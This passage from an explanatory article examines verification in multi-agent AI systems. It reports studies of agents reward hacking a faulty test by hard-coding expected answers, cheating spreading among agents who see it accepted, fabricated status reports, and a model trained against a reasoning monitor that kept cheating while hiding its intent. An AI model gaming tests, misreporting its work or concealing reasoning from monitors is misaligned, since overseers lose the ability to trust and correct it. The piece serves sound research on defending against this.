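This is good evidence that a second check by a similar model can be wasteful, but the advice may not apply to every worker or every kind of check. The Opus 5 guide is mostly about a model checking its own work, while an orchestrator has to judge work it didn't watch. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 says the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The guide also gives no figures for the comparison behind "no loss in quality", so developers can't tell whether the comparison would have detected a rare but serious error.

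The advice also varies between models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends making verification explicit on long jobs, and says that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than a model criticizing its own work. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers to treat a technique that names a model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it with another. It also lists verification on coding tasks as one way the smaller models Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 differ from their predecessors. Developers often use smaller models as subagents, so a strong orchestrator's habits may be a poor guide to the reports it receives.

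Lower error rates don't always justify less checking, because developers also give better models more important work. If *p* falls by a factor of ten and *L* rises by the same factor, a check is worth as much as before. Matching a quotation or comparing two commits takes so little work that it remains worthwhile even at very low error rates.

A developer can settle the question for a particular system by running the same jobs with and without the verifier and counting errors and costs. The sample has to be large enough to include errors. If one job in 50 has a serious mistake, a sample of 20 will include no such mistakes about two-thirds of the time.

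### Accurate reports or convincing evidence?

Requiring evidence might make a worker more careful, or it might teach the worker what evidence gets a report accepted. Some evidence supports the first possibility. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check each claim against a tool result before reporting progress, and to say explicitly if something is unverified. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports", even on tasks designed to produce them. Anthropic gives no rates, but the instruction is easy to try on any worker.

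*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers less hopeful evidence from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed this test, so agents could pass it only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The instructions prohibited cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty.

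A worker faces a similar choice if the orchestrator demands a quotation giving the removal date for `send_batch()` and the vendor hasn't announced one. The worker can report that it found no date or produce something that looks like an answer.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first experiment, 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In another, telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. An orchestrator that announces exactly what evidence it will accept could have the same effect, although Vaid didn't test reports.

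Cheating spread easily once it was accepted. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats didn't stop the spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who saw them in the record also cheated. A likely reason is that the record showed them code that passed the test.

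Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record was unlabeled, and 82% if it was labeled "accepted". In a separate experiment with one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

These results favor keeping workers' contexts separate. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. An orchestrator should also keep rejected work out of other workers' view and tell them promptly when a test is faulty.

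Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments don't show why, but this result means that demands for evidence probably don't push every model toward cheating.

All of these agents had fixed weights, so the experiments can't show what a model would learn from training that rewards good evidence. Vaid cites a related 2025 result from Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor that read a model's reasoning to detect reward hacking. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

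A verifier that rewards persuasive evidence could teach an agent the same lesson. Sanayei and colleagues suggest using SAURON's verdicts as training rewards, but they haven't tried it, and they warn that their tests with inserted faults don't show how it would perform against an agent trained to exploit it. Having the harness record the evidence should lower the risk, but the agent could still learn to run a narrow test that it knows will pass. Training would also need to reward the agent for honestly reporting that a check failed or wasn't run, and developers would need to test the agent with checks not used in training.
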